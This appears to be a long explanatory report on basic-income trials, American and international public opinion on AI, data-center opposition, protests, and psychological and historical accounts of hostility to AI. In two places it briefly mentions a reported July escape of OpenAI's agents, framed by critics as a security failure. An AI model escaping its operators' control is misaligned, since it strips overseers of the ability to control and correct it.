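In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid for the trial with donations, and researchers at the German Institute for Economic Research compared the 122 recipients with about 1,580 other people. Both groups worked about 40 hours a week on average. Recipients saved more, changed jobs more often and reported better mental health. With so few recipients, the researchers might easily have missed a reduction in hours as small as the American one.

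The American charity GiveDirectly pays everyone in a village, which lets researchers study whole communities. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that over the first two years, people did not work less overall, but many moved from working for others to running small businesses. People who expected 12 years of payments did better than those who expected only two, and they often pooled their money so that each member of a savings club could get a large sum in turn. In a survey early in the pandemic, recipients were somewhat less likely to be hungry, ill or depressed.

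Another GiveDirectly program in Kenya gave poor households about $1,000 each. Michael Walker and colleagues found in 2025 that it cut infant deaths by nearly half. Where people cannot afford food or a trip to a hospital, cash can do far more for health than it did in Illinois.

Every Alaska resident qualifies for the state's annual dividend, so there is no control group within the state. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had similar trends before the dividend began. Employment did not fall, but the share of people who worked part time rose by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend may lead some Alaskans to work less while their spending creates jobs for others. Lorenz Kueng estimates that households spend about a quarter of the dividend soon after it arrives. A study of newborns found that it raised birth weights slightly. Police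 record more incidents involving alcohol and drugs, but fewer thefts, in the weeks after payment.

These results count strongly against the fear that people will stop working as soon as they get free money. The American recipients did work less, but that is a problem mainly while employers want more workers. If AI takes over most jobs, it will matter much more whether the payments are enough to live on.

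### What the trials leave out

None of the trials raised taxes on the people who took part. To fund payments of $1,000 a month entirely from wages, the government would need an extra 27 cents of every dollar workers earn. Such a tax might discourage work far more than the payments did. Taxing AI profits instead would avoid much of this effect, but only if the profits were large enough.

A trial that pays a thousand people scattered across two states is also too small to affect prices such as rent, but giving 267 million adults an extra $1,000 a month might raise them. The best evidence on prices is from the Kenyan program that gave households $1,000. Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) studied 653 villages where the money amounted to about 15 percent of the local economy, and found that prices rose by only about 0.1 percent. Village shops and mills could serve more customers without expanding,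 but American cities with few empty apartments could not house more tenants without building.

Attitudes to work may also change too slowly for a trial to measure. Someone who receives money for three years will need a job afterward, and nearly everyone they know still has one. A generation that grew up with a permanent income might choose differently. Alaska's dividend is permanent and universal, but it is too small to live on. The 12-year payments in Kenya, which continue until about 2030, are more informative on this point.

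Above all, the trials gave people extra money in places where jobs existed. A worker displaced by AI might instead lose a $60,000 salary, along with daily company and a sense of being useful, and receive a $12,000 payment. To measure what work provides apart from pay, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. One group received paid work, another received about the same amount of money without work, and the third received neither. Paid work improved people's well-being much more than money alone did, and two thirds of the workers were willing to continue without pay.

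People in a refugee camp have little to do besides work, so the result may not apply to people with more freedom. Retired people often live happily without jobs, but most of them expected to stop working, had years to prepare, and have friends who stopped at about the same age.

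## What the public thinks of AI and what it wants done

In June 2026, 52 percent of American adults said they felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, the same share as in the summer of 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Yet news coverage in 2026 suggested that the public had recently changed its mind. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that Americans were "increasingly turning against artificial intelligence".

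### What changed, and when

In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. It jumped to 52 percent by August 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The 2021 question began with a short definition of AI (Pew Research Center, 2026, question list). The 2022 question had no definition and got almost the same result, so dropping the definition cannot explain the jump.

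Other pollsters found that opinion of AI improved until 2025 and then got worse again. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent. RMG Research asked registered voters whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. "Good" led by 1 point in June 2023, by 20 points in July 2025 and by 1 point again that December, according to Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025).

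Bloomberg was reporting a Quinnipiac poll in which 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. Opinion in 2026 was much more negative than in 2025 but little different from 2023, because it had improved in between. Pew's results barely showed that improvement, perhaps because more than a third of people choose "equally concerned and excited" every year.

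Pew's steady total also hides two opposite movements. This is the percentage of each age group that was more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 56 | 59 |

Since 2023, concern about AI has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. In 2026, for the first time, a majority of adults under 30 were mainly concerned.

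The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026, according to Pew. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61 to 73 percent. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact also rose, from 41 to 53 percent in a year, with much of the increase among Democrats, as Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*.

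Opinion moved fastest on data centers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share of Americans opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 49 percent in February and March 2026 to 61 percent in June and July. A different sample is unlikely to have caused the change, because opposition rose by about as much among the 1,241 people interviewed both times, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Opposition rose by 15 points among Republicans and 16 points among people over 65, the party and age group that had objected least in the spring.

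Over those four months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed, from 42 to 39 percent. People evidently turned against data centers without thinking any worse of AI.

### How the question changes the answer

Whether most Americans say they dislike AI depends partly on the answer choices a poll offers. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 percent said AI was bad for society, according to WOND Radio's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), a copy of ABC's story. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in a late September poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago.

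| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | Does more AI in daily life make you more excited, more concerned, or both equally? | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% both |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 citizens | Will AI's impact on the US over ten years be positive or negative? | 39% negative, 18% positive, 35% equal |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |
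| ABC, Post and Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |

Nearly everyone in the ABC poll took a side, while more than a third of Annenberg's respondents chose the middle answer. Of the Annenberg respondents who took a side, 68 percent were negative, a larger share than in the ABC poll. A Marquette Law School poll without a middle group found 65 percent against AI and 35 percent in favor, according to Pluribus News. Negative views outnumber positive ones in all of these polls, but whether a headline can say "most Americans" may depend on how the pollster counted the undecided.

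Poll results vary most on local data centers. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports that Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, found more support than opposition in May. An earlier survey by Navigator Research had a similar result. But 65 percent were opposed in Quinnipiac's March poll, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), as were 75 percent in an August poll by Embold Research, according to Common Dreams.

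| Pollster | When | Support | Oppose | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | By January 2026 | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 21% | 49% | 30% |
| Quinnipiac | March 2026 | – | 65% | – |
| Milltown Partners | May 2026 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 14% | 61% | 25% |
| Embold | August 2026 | – | 75% | – |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | – | 72% | – |

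Offering a "neither" option lowers measured opposition, because some people who mildly dislike the idea will choose it. But Annenberg offered that option too, and found much more opposition than Milltown did two months later. The samples may explain some of the difference. Annenberg used a panel chosen at random from the population, while Milltown recruited registered voters from online panels and surveyed extra people in five states with data center projects. Quinnipiac and Embold asked specifically about AI data centers, which may have raised their figures.

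Milltown works for AI labs, so its questions deserve close scrutiny. But in the same survey, 49 percent supported a moratorium on building new data centers and 16 percent opposed one, a result its clients probably did not want. Only 8 percent of the people who opposed data centers knew of one near their home. By the autumn, most Americans opposed having one nearby, which is consistent with how they voted on local measures in November.

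### Who is worried

Young Americans now tend to be more negative about AI than older ones. In the ABC poll, 65 percent of adults under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. In Annenberg's summer survey, 70 percent of adults under 30 opposed a local data center, compared with 57 percent of people 65 and over. But people over 65 are still the most concerned group in Pew's series, and YouGov (2026) found that adults under 45 were more likely than older people to think AI was advancing at about the right pace.

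Unfamiliarity with AI does not explain why young people are hostile to it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57 percent of adults under 50 used ChatGPT in February 2026, twice the share among older adults. Among people of the same age, however, those who use AI a lot think better of it. Annenberg found that 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users, and the gap remained after controlling for age, party, education and income.

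Using AI may improve people's opinions of it, or people who like AI may use it more. The second explanation probably matters a good deal, because the public as a whole did not become friendlier to AI as the share of adults who use chatbots rose from about a third in 2024 to about half in 2026. Heavy users and non-users also have similar opinions on data centers, which 60 percent of heavy users and 64 percent of non-users oppose. In the ABC poll, half said AI was good for them personally, but only 42 percent said it was good for society.

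Democrats are more worried than Republicans, and the gap may be growing. In a YouGov poll in late May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll in late September, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought so. Trump had come out against a slowdown by then, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the two pollsters use different samples and wording, so the change could be smaller than it looks.

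Trust in the government to regulate AI has followed the party in power. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in its ability to do so fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

Women are generally warier of AI than men. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 22 percent of men but only 12 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. In December 2025, Fox News found women more likely than men to favor careful development over a race with countries like China. Education seems to matter too, at least among women. Those without a college degree were among the most negative groups in an April 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), with 60 percent viewing AI unfavorably.

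### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited about it. The share was 50 percent in the United States and Italy and 16 percent in South Korea. Men and people with more education tended to be more excited. Younger adults were also more excited in many countries, which makes the trend among young Americans more striking.

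Unlike Pew, the polling company Ipsos included China in a 2024 survey. 83 percent of people there thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 80 percent in Indonesia, 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*.

Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole. Some may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. Both problems probably inflate the Chinese figure, but the 44-point gap is too large to dismiss. American polls are therefore poor evidence that China's leaders face public pressure to slow down. Like Americans before 2025, people in several other Western countries warmed to AI between 2022 and 2024, including by 10 points in Germany and France.

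### Slower, safer and more regulated

Americans agree most on regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 percent, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 percent said it had done too much. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74 percent said the government was not doing enough, up from 69 percent in 2025. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), 59 percent preferred strict regulation, while 25 percent preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

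People are much less sure who should regulate AI. Voters in the December Fox News poll divided almost evenly among the technology industry (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent). In Annenberg's spring survey, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead over the states, and a third were unsure. Two thirds of Americans have little or no confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively, and in the ABC poll about half trusted neither party on AI.

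Most people also want AI development to slow down, but support for stopping it depends heavily on how the question is asked. Eight in ten voters in the Fox News poll preferred careful development to rapid advancement. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet in a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban, just under two thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. People asked about a single proposal often agree to it, especially when it includes a reassuring phrase such as "until safety is proven", but may prefer a milder one when given a choice.

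The same caution applies to the 68 percent of voters who backed the Sanders and Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). That poll appeared about two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill, so voters can only have judged a description of it, and few would have known about the 20-year prison terms or the six precursor traits. A narrower question may be a better guide to opinion on superintelligence itself. More than half of voters opposed companies building it, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

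Most supporters of restraint don't seem to be thinking about extinction. In the ABC poll, a third of Americans saw a high risk that AI would cause it, compared with 65 percent who saw a high risk to many jobs and 73 percent who saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll want the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and about as many want the same for protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half want competing with China to be a high priority, which is the administration's main reason for not slowing down.

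Annenberg asked people about AI's effects on 13 areas of life. Medical research was the only one in which more people expected AI to do good than harm, by 57 percent to 16. Expectations were worst for personal privacy, where 6 percent expected good and 69 percent expected harm.

Support for cash payments is weaker than support for regulation. In August 2020, 54 percent of Americans told Pew that they opposed a universal basic income of $1,000 a month and 45 percent favored it, though two thirds of adults under 30 were in favor. Linking the payment to AI may not produce a majority either. When Gallup and Northeastern University asked in 2017 about a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI, 48 percent supported it and 52 percent did not. Both polls are old, and opinion may have changed as more people came to expect job losses.

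The leading plans for public ownership of AI companies date from 2026, so no long series of polls on them exists. Answers would probably vary greatly with the wording of the question, because a pollster could fairly describe Sanders's fund either as a check for $1,000 a year or as the government taking half of every large AI company.

### Payments or limits

In *Automation and the Welfare State* (2019), Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda analyzed European surveys and found that people in routine occupations, which are the easiest to automate, favored government redistribution more than others did. The link was strongest among people with high incomes, who had the most to lose. But people in routine jobs differ from others in many ways, so this comparison cannot prove that the risk of automation caused their views.

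Experiments can test cause and effect more directly, and most of their results are less encouraging for supporters of redistribution. For *No Rage Against the Machines*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in which she gave some American workers information about how automation was affecting jobs. The information made them more convinced that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. In a later study, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Zhang told different groups of Americans that very powerful AI would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Even the early dates did little to change support for retraining or a basic income.

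In *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022), Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh gave American workers information about the risk to their own jobs and found that, unlike in Zhang's study, the perceived risk did affect support for redistribution. Their information may have had an effect because it was more personal than Zhang's, since people who hear a general warning can assume that somebody else will lose the job.

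Unlike these studies, *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), by Aina Gallego and colleagues, directly compares payments with limits on the technology. It found that workers in Spain who worried about technology were no more likely than others to want compensation, but they tended to support policies to slow technological change. In the United States, CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) found that people who expect AI to reduce jobs are also more likely to want it restricted, though this is only a correlation.

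Fear of automation therefore seems more likely to produce demands for restriction than for payments. The evidence is thin, because the Spanish study predates ChatGPT and reading a paragraph about automation is different from losing a job to it. Andy Hall, a Stanford professor quoted by Axios, expects a "real populist backlash" if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI. If he is right, politicians who offer to restrict AI may benefit sooner than those who offer a share of its profits.

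### Protest and violence

Americans are growing angrier about AI, but few act on it beyond voting. Rutgers found that the share who feel angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. The largest protests have mostly been about data centers, with rallies in dozens of states. In December 2025, residents of Saline, Michigan, demonstrated against a $7 billion project on local farmland. Protests against frontier AI itself tend to be small. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and only a few people joined the strike there or in London.

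Violence is much rarer still. On 10 April 2026 somebody attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco with a Molotov cocktail. Police arrested a man from Texas, and in June they were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). New details about the man's mental health emerged when he appeared in court on 8 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He had not yet been tried, and the judge set a date for a preliminary hearing to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial.

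The same month, somebody attacked the home of a city councilman in Indianapolis. Local officials are easier targets than Altman, since most have no guards and their neighbors know where they live.

If 30 percent of American adults are angry about AI, that is about 80 million people. Even a hundred violent attackers would be one in 800,000 of them, so these crimes are very poor evidence of what the rest want. The attacks could still have a disproportionate effect on decisions about AI, because a council member who fears for her family may vote differently on a data center or decide not to run again.

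## Why some people fear or resent AI

Researchers and critics explain hostility to AI in at least five ways. People may be protecting their livelihoods, or AI may have the features that make any danger seem worse. They may distrust the companies and officials in charge of it, or believe that some uses of it are simply wrong, or news coverage may have made them panic. More than one explanation can apply to the same person, such as an illustrator who has lost commissions and also thinks machine-made pictures are a kind of fraud, so researchers and critics mainly disagree about how much of the hostility each one accounts for.

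### Protecting a living

The first Luddites worked with machines every day, although "Luddite" now means somebody who dislikes new technology. In 1811 stocking makers in Nottinghamshire began smashing the knitting frames of employers who had cut their pay. Knitting frames had existed for more than 200 years by then. Parliament had outlawed trade unions in 1799, which left workers no legal way to bargain. According to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, the Luddites also wanted minimum wages, lower prices and an end to hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. In one of their songs, they asked for "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price".

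In 1952, the historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot." He argued that breaking frames hurt an employer much as a strike would, whether or not the workers objected to the frames themselves. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), also considered the Luddites rational but thought they were defending more than wages. Parliament was repealing laws that had protected skilled trades, and the Luddites came from communities that believed custom should limit what an owner could do with a machine. The foreword to Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Une armée de justiciers*, a French edition of Thompson's chapter on the Luddites, cites pride in good work as another motive. The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed woolen cloth with heavy hand shears, were closer to the modern stereotype of Luddites because new shearing frames threatened to replace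 them.

Historians can learn from letters, songs and trial records what some rioters wanted, but not how much the machines mattered compared with hunger or politics. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) measured this for a later wave of unrest. In the late summer of 1830, farm workers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, and riots spread across much of England under the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing. Threshing, which separates grain from the husk, had been the main winter work in the countryside. Machines driven by horses or water could do months of this work in weeks, as Caprettini and Voth explain in a policy brief quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019).

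The two economists used newspaper advertisements to find where farmers had threshing machines, and found more riots in those places. That alone is weak evidence that the machines caused the riots, since farmers with rebellious workers might have bought machines to replace them. So the economists also looked at soil type, which unrest could not affect. Heavy soil suited wheat, the crop the machines handled best. Parishes with heavy soil had more machines and more riots, which suggests that the machines caused the unrest, provided heavy soil did not cause riots in some other way.

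There was less rioting where workers could find other jobs. The machines increased rioting more where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had already made workers poorer. The American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020) concludes that the unrest "was never just resistance to technology". The courts had 19 people hanged and sent nearly 500 to Australia, but the rioters did slow the adoption of the machines. The 2017 version of *Rage Against the Machines* found that people in the affected areas adopted and patented new technology more slowly for decades.

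If people resist AI for the same reason as the stocking makers, hostility should be strongest among those whose work it can do and who have no other work to turn to. They might also use the technology while resenting it, as the stocking makers did. O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *‘I don’t need help’*, report Gallup polling in which more American workers were trying AI in their jobs but skepticism was still widespread. Material interest explains the views of retired people less well. Adults over 65 are the most concerned age group in Pew's surveys, although few of them have a job to lose.

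### Dread, novelty and control

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th, below swimming. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, but the public's did not.

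Slovic found that two groups of features explained much of the difference. People "dread" a hazard if it could kill many people at once, or if they can't control it and did not choose to face it. They also worry more about hazards that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood by scientists. A small accident involving such a hazard can frighten people because they see it as a sign of worse to come. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no known deaths but greatly increased opposition to nuclear power.

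Frontier AI has nearly all of these features. It is new, its developers cannot fully explain its behavior, most people had no say in building it, and the worst case is that everyone dies. Slovic's theory therefore predicts that people will fear AI that acts alone in matters of life and death more than AI that a person can switch off.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans for *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. On a scale from 1 to 7, letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons scored 1.31 for acceptability, the lowest of 100 items. Thanking an AI assistant scored highest, at 6.01. Perceived risk and benefit together predicted about 70 percent of the variation in acceptability. Adding whether people thought a use was dishonest, unnatural or made it harder to hold anyone accountable raised this to 91 percent. That figure is partly inflated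 because the same people judged both the qualities and the acceptability. When Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the five qualities predicted 47 percent.

Risk perception may also explain part of why women worry more than men about AI, since they also worry more about many other hazards. In 1994 James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz found that the gap between men's and women's views of environmental hazards in America came largely from about 30 percent of white men, who rated nearly every risk as very low. These men had more education, higher incomes and more trust in authorities than other people. Nonwhite men gave answers closer to women's, so an innate difference between the sexes is unlikely to explain the gap.

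Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada and found that women saw AI as riskier than men did, partly because women were less inclined to take risks in general and partly because their jobs were more exposed to AI. The International Labour Organization estimates that in rich countries, 9.6 percent of women's jobs are in the occupations that generative AI could most easily automate, compared with 3.5 percent of men's. In the survey, the gap between women's and men's support for AI disappeared when the researchers described its benefits for employment as certain.

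The evidence on experience only partly fits this theory. Novelty should wear off as people use AI, and Eriksson and colleagues did find that people with more experience accepted more uses of it. But concern has risen most among young adults, who use it more than anyone else. Using AI is also different from understanding it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who understand AI less are usually keener on it, because they are more likely to see it as magical. If ignorance were the main source of fear, these people should have been more afraid.

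### Distrust of the people in charge

Hardly anyone can inspect a frontier model, so most people have to decide whom to believe. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2000 that people who trusted the managers of a hazard saw it as less risky, but only when they knew little about the hazard. Distrust of AI companies or their regulators should therefore lead to fear of AI.

Distrust is widespread among Americans. According to Pew, the share who trust the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time fell from 73 percent in 1958 to 17 percent in September 2025. Trust is easier to lose than to gain. A company gets no news coverage for running a data center safely for a year, but the escape of OpenAI's agents in July made news around the world. The fortunes investors have made from AI and the secret negotiations over data centers give people more reason to suspect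 that the benefits will go to someone else.

AI executives may have added to the distrust by predicting job losses. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Workers who hear this learn that a company expects to make money from technology that may put them out of work.

People who distrust AI companies can still believe their warnings, because a warning appears to go against a company's interest. A promise to cure cancer is less credible because a company would make it whether or not it could keep it. The evidence that such warnings change opinion is indirect. More Americans in 2026 than in 2024 expected AI to lead to job losses, but young graduates were struggling to find work in those years, which may also explain the change. If the warnings work like the information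 in Baobao Zhang's experiments, they make people more pessimistic without changing the policies they want.

Companies probably can't restore trust by explaining their technology better. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* reports an experiment in which people's trust depended more on their emotions and on how much they thought society would benefit than on how well they understood what they were reading.

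Distrust alone, however, cannot explain why concern about AI jumped in 2023. Americans had lost faith in Washington long before then, and many had complained about technology companies for years while using their products every day. Something else, most obviously the arrival of ChatGPT, must have turned that distrust toward AI.

### Moral conviction

Some people may object to AI even when it does good, just as most people think it is wrong to sell a vote even to a buyer who would use it well. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, tests for this kind of objection in four steps.

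The psychologists first analyzed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used roughly as much moral language as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified food, and its use surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. But headlines reflect editors' choices more than public opinion.

They next asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, such as making art, helping with legal work and providing companionship. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 percent were opposed outright. Most of these opponents showed three signs that psychologists associate with moral conviction:

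- Consequence insensitivity: they would oppose the use even if it proved safe and beneficial.
- Quantity insensitivity: they thought a little of it was as bad as a lot.
- Universalism: they thought it was wrong everywhere, whatever the local custom.

The first version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that, for three of the four AI uses it covered, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits. Such people are a minority of the public. Even for a use that 44 percent of Americans oppose, just over half of the opponents would be about 22 percent of Americans.

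Third, the psychologists looked for a common attitude behind the answers. The statistical model that fitted best gave each person a single number, representing a general moral attitude to AI. This suggests that someone's view of AI art helps predict her view of AI lawyers, which would be unlikely if people judged each use by its own risks and benefits. The opponents mostly gave practical reasons for their views, but the psychologists suspect they found these reasons after forming the views.

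A single factor is weaker evidence that opposition to AI is moral than it may appear, because someone who distrusts all AI companies would also tend to oppose every use of their products. The single factor explains why some people are more hostile than others to AI in general. It is compatible with the five separate qualities that Eriksson and colleagues found, which explain why the public accepts some uses more than others.

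The psychologists invited earlier participants back after 75 or 573 days and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People whose moral opposition had been one standard deviation stronger (roughly the typical distance from the average) used AI 42 percent less, or about six times for every ten times the average person used it. Whatever the first survey measured, it lasted for many months and affected people's behavior even when they gave up a benefit by avoiding AI.

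### When people answer "no matter what"

Consequence insensitivity is the most disputed part of this evidence, and psychologists studying genetically modified food have argued about it for a decade. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reported that 64 percent of Americans opposed the technology and that 71 percent of those opponents wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. In a reply, *No Absolutism Here* (2016), Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein pointed out that the best predictor of opposition in the same data was how much harm people thought the food did, which should not matter to people who are truly indifferent to consequences.

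Edward Royzman and colleagues then questioned whether people had understood the question. Across five studies in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, most apparent absolutists either misread it or could not give a valid answer. Someone certain that the food causes cancer may be unable to imagine it being safe, and may say "prohibit it" because she rejects the premise. Absolutism fell to nearly zero once the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it validly. When they helped opponents imagine a world where the food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

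Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, answered with surveys of 1,599 people in three countries. They classified 81 percent of American opponents, 87 percent of German ones and 93 percent of French ones as consequence-insensitive. These people were less willing than other opponents to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it. Simple misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain all of their answers, but strong fear could produce the same behavior. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, found that people who are easily "creeped out" by strange events were more likely to want absolute restrictions on new technology. Some apparent moral conviction may therefore be the dread that Slovic studied.

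Older research suggests that people who say an act is never acceptable will often allow exceptions, though less often than Royzman's results imply. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked 50 students whether certain acts could ever be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. Fifty-eight percent said "never" to cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest, but 69 percent of those could think of a benefit that might justify it when asked to try. Across all 13 acts, however, the students changed only about a tenth of their "never" answers. Lim and Baron found in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States that such answers did not seem to be posturing or merely a sign of strong feeling.

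Most objections to AI seem to depend on how well it works. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30 percent of these occupations with AI as it was, and 58 percent if AI did the job better and more cheaply than people. A few occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off-limits however good the AI was. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no*, which covers 163 earlier studies, reports that people prefer AI when it seems more capable and the task does not call for personal treatment.

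Fixed moral beliefs about AI therefore probably exist, but among fewer people and about fewer uses than the "no matter what" answers suggest. The most direct test would be to ask Royzman's clarified questions about AI, which nobody has done yet. Such beliefs may also form slowly. Researchers writing in Scientific American found no strong automatic preference for human art over AI art among people who had been taught nothing about AI.

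### Moral panic

In sociology, a moral panic is disproportionate public alarm about a group or thing that is cast as a danger to society. Stanley Cohen made the term famous with a 1972 book about two British youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. At Easter 1964, some of them fought and broke windows in the seaside town of Clacton. Newspapers exaggerated the damage. Politicians and other authorities then denounced the young people as a threat to society, experts offered remedies, and the police and courts cracked down. Cohen called the targets of such alarm "folk devils".

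In their November paper *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental effects, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix argue that the panic about AI is unusual because the people selling the technology lead it. Like other critics, they think that warnings of catastrophe advertise the product and can lead to regulatory capture. They add that such warnings make a security failure like the July escape sound like a rogue machine's behavior instead of OpenAI's mistake.

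Luccioni and LaCroix also blame the vagueness of the word "AI". Protesters who vandalized Mila, a research institute in Montreal, wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls, although a research institute and a giant data center have little in common. Companies benefit from the same confusion when they defend energy-intensive language models by pointing to the much smaller programs that scientists use to study the climate. Luccioni and LaCroix consider the underlying grievances real. They cite a 2026 study in which 99 percent of the artists polled disliked AI and 85 percent refused to use it, and they think talk of extinction distracts from such complaints.

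The main objection is that many people who share the fear have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell made their careers in universities. Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that some of the field's most revered researchers have issued such warnings, but they treat company leaders as the main source. A company may well repeat a warning for selfish reasons, but its motives do not weaken Hinton's reasons for giving it.

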